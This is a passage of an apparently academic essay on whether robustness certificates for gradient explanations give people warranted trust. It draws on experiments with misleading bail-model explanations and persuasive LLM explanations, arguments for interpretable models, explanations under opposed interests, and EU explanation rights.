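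By this definition, a sound certificate warrants trust in one narrow contract, that the explanation will not change by more than a stated amount within the box, because there would be no certificate if it could change by more. The certificate does not warrant trust in the model's predictions. For example, if we replace the weights of a linear loan model with random numbers, its predictions become worthless, but the gradient of its score is still constant across inputs, so the certified widths for input changes are still zero.

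Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish trust in a model's reasoning from trust in tests of its behaviour. A patient might trust one doctor for citing respected studies and another for a long record of correct diagnoses. An explanation can support trust in the reasoning, but only if the user understands how the model really reasons and already has some idea of what good reasoning is. A certificate is a test, and a test warrants trust only if a model that breaks the contract cannot pass it. A certificate meets this condition when the contract is about stability, but not when it is about accuracy or fairness.

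### From a certificate to warranted trust

To argue that a certified explanation gives people good reason to trust a model's decisions, one needs four premises:

1. The explanation is stable, so small changes to the input or the parameters barely alter it.
2. The explanation is faithful, so it correctly reports what the model's output depends on.
3. The reader understands the explanation.
4. With the explanation, the reader relies on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

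A certificate proves that an explanation is stable within the certified box. It also partly supports the claim that the explanation is faithful, because narrow bounds on how the gradient varies with the input limit how inaccurately it can describe the model inside that box, but it provides no evidence about the person reading the explanation.

An explanation can be faithful without being stable. If a network calculates the charge for a parcel from either its weight or its volume, a faithful explanation changes abruptly near the point where the network switches from one to the other. The lack of a certificate is therefore not enough reason to distrust an explanation.

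Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson who doesn't know how an expert should approach a task cannot judge a model's reasoning, however simple the model is. They also cite an experiment in which even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models developed unwarranted trust. A certificate gives the reader more to understand, including the size of the box and the threshold for a change. Someone who sees the word "certified" beside a saliency map could easily think it refers to the prediction.

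People can also easily mistake more reliance for better reliance. Suppose a model advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions, and people follow 70% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. Then a certificate makes them more confident, and both rates rise by 20 percentage points. Wrong decisions fall from 34 to 22 if the model is right 80 times, but rise from 42 to 46 if it is right only 40 times. In both cases, people are no better than before at telling right advice from wrong. Whether the extra reliance helps depends on the model's accuracy, which the certificate does not measure.

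### Misleading explanations of a bail model

Wicker and colleagues do not list a test on people among their contributions. Experiments with other kinds of explanation show how readers can make mistakes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which information a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and most often wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not the two items the students wanted, and it was 83% accurate.

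The model was a list of if-then rules, so they could show it to people directly. They also wrote three other rule lists as explanations of it that each gave nearly the same predictions as the model. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would trust the model |
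|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both desired items | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both desired items but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are uncertain, and one or two people could account for the gap between 70% and 88%. But the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, even though they had been warned in the instructions that the explanations showed only correlations.

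An explanation can omit race and still match the model's predictions because other features carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can even agree with a model on every case while naming the wrong feature. If two features always have the same value, a rule based on either one gives the same predictions.

These explanations were rules for the whole model, not gradients for single decisions. But the students mistakenly judged the model by which features they saw in the explanations, and a certificate would not have corrected that, just as it does not reveal that the loan model is deceptive.

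In a separate test, six of the students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated people of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group is very small, but the result suggests that letting people choose the questions may protect them better than a guarantee about a single answer.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations written by a language model rather than gradient-based ones. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions from a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, each with an answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers told the model to justify the given answer in a particular style, such as with citations or in a neutral tone. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for their rating.

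Participants said they based their rating on the explanation about 65% of the time. For those ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Results varied widely between other groups of ratings.

| Ratings included | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cited the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
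| Participant cited their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |

Fan and colleagues say in their abstract that people trusted the two kinds of explanation almost equally, but this is true only when participants cited the explanation. Across all questions, participants rated right answers about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. People who notice a mistake are likely to cite their own knowledge, so those who cited the explanation may mostly be people who noticed no mistake.

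In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones, which is more worrying. They also rated wrong answers 0.2 points higher than right ones on hard questions. Every question came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much people would have trusted the answers alone. It does show that a well-written explanation often fails to help people who cannot check the answer themselves.

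Neither experiment showed anyone a robustness certificate. An experiment that did could be based on the test for warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues propose. Some participants would see a gradient explanation with a certificate and others would see the same explanation without it. Half of each group would use an accurate model and half a deliberately impaired one. If the certificate raised reliance on both models equally, the added trust would be unwarranted.

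The task would also have to be difficult and carry some risk. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had different incentives from people who make high-stakes decisions.

### What developers and auditors gain

The case for certificates is stronger when an expert is inspecting the model. Suppose a developer sees that the saliency map for a chest X-ray highlights one corner of the image. Without a certificate, the highlight could depend on the exact values of a few pixels, and the map for a nearly identical image might highlight the lung instead. If a certificate rules this out, the developer can look for another cause, such as a hospital's tag. Testing noisy copies of the image would give some evidence that the map is stable, but could miss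 a copy that changes it.

This use requires much less of the public. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can gain warranted trust through an expert's assessment without understanding the model. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that engineers already use formal verification for security protocols and hardware. People who use these products do not need to read the proofs.

However, the comparison with hardware works only if the proof covers what people need. Proving that a chip multiplies correctly gives its buyer the assurance they want, but a loan applicant wants a fair decision, and proving that an explanation is stable does not show that the decision was fair. An auditor would have to combine the certificate with tests of the model's accuracy, its fairness and the faithfulness of the explanation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang likewise describe verification as one technique within a wider process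 that needs regulation and clear accountability. They recommend it mainly where safety or security is critical, because it takes so much computation.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use interpretable models instead, such as short lists of rules or models with few features. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model computes.

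Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, readers cannot know whether to trust it in their own case. This argument works best against explanations that are simplified copies of a model, like the rule lists in the bail experiment. A gradient instead gives the model's exact slope at one input, and a certificate for input changes limits how wrong that slope can be for nearby inputs.

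Rudin also objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image matter but not how the network uses them, and this objection applies to certified gradients. In one of Rudin's examples, a picture's saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "flute". Certifying both maps would prove that each is stable, but a reader still could not tell from them why the network chose one label over the other.

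Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. Deep learning has a larger advantage on images, where interpretability is also harder to define, but Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

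Gradient certification training fits this pattern, since it reduced accuracy on medical images but not on the two financial datasets. If a network can become almost linear across all realistic loan applications without losing accuracy, the bank could use a linear model instead and publish its weights.

The bail experiment also supports Rudin, because most students who saw the actual rules rejected the model. But a simple model can still mislead, as the deceptive loan model does with only three weights. Requiring the model to use as few features as possible would remove tax, which adds no information, and leave weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income.

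### When the provider and the recipient have opposed interests

A bank that has refused a loan has little reason to give the applicant an explanation that would help them challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are trivial or harmful when interests conflict in this way. They accept that such explanations are useful for scientific discovery and for debugging, a cooperative use in which everyone wants the most informative explanation.

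People can build trust by explaining things to each other because someone who keeps giving false explanations eventually loses that trust. Bordt and colleagues point out that this requires a long relationship and some way to check what the person says. An applicant may deal with a bank only once and have no way to check its explanation.

The bank can also influence the explanation without falsifying anything. It chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices matter:

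- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations of the same prediction could differ considerably.
- On the German Credit dataset, a common model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.
- On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

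A certificate does not limit these choices, so the bank can compare many combinations, pick one that gives a convenient explanation, and certify that explanation. Bordt and colleagues mention robustness to small changes among the properties an outside examiner could test, but they describe it as a check on internal consistency. Passing this check doesn't show that one explanation is more correct than another.

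They also argue that an examiner who can test explanations does not need them. Checking whether an explanation matches a model requires running the model on chosen inputs, and an examiner who can do that can test the decisions directly. In the loan example, the examiner could submit two applications that differ only in gender. The scores would differ as much under the deceptive model as under the honest one, which would reveal the discrimination that the deceptive model's certified explanation hides.

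Bordt and colleagues go too far when they call explanations useless to anyone who can query the model. The gender test works because the examiner already suspects gender. An examiner of an X-ray classifier might not think to test for a hospital tag, but a saliency map could suggest that test if the tag is in the image. Bordt and colleagues allow that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner, not the provider, designs and runs them. A certificate could help in such a test by showing that the map does not depend on tiny details of the chosen image.

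Interpretable models may not solve the problem of opposed interests either. Bordt and colleagues expected them to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial settings.

### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues report that under official guidance this means a simple account of the reasons or criteria behind a decision, not necessarily a full description of the algorithm.

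Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but the article does not require the explanation to be stable under small changes. The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.
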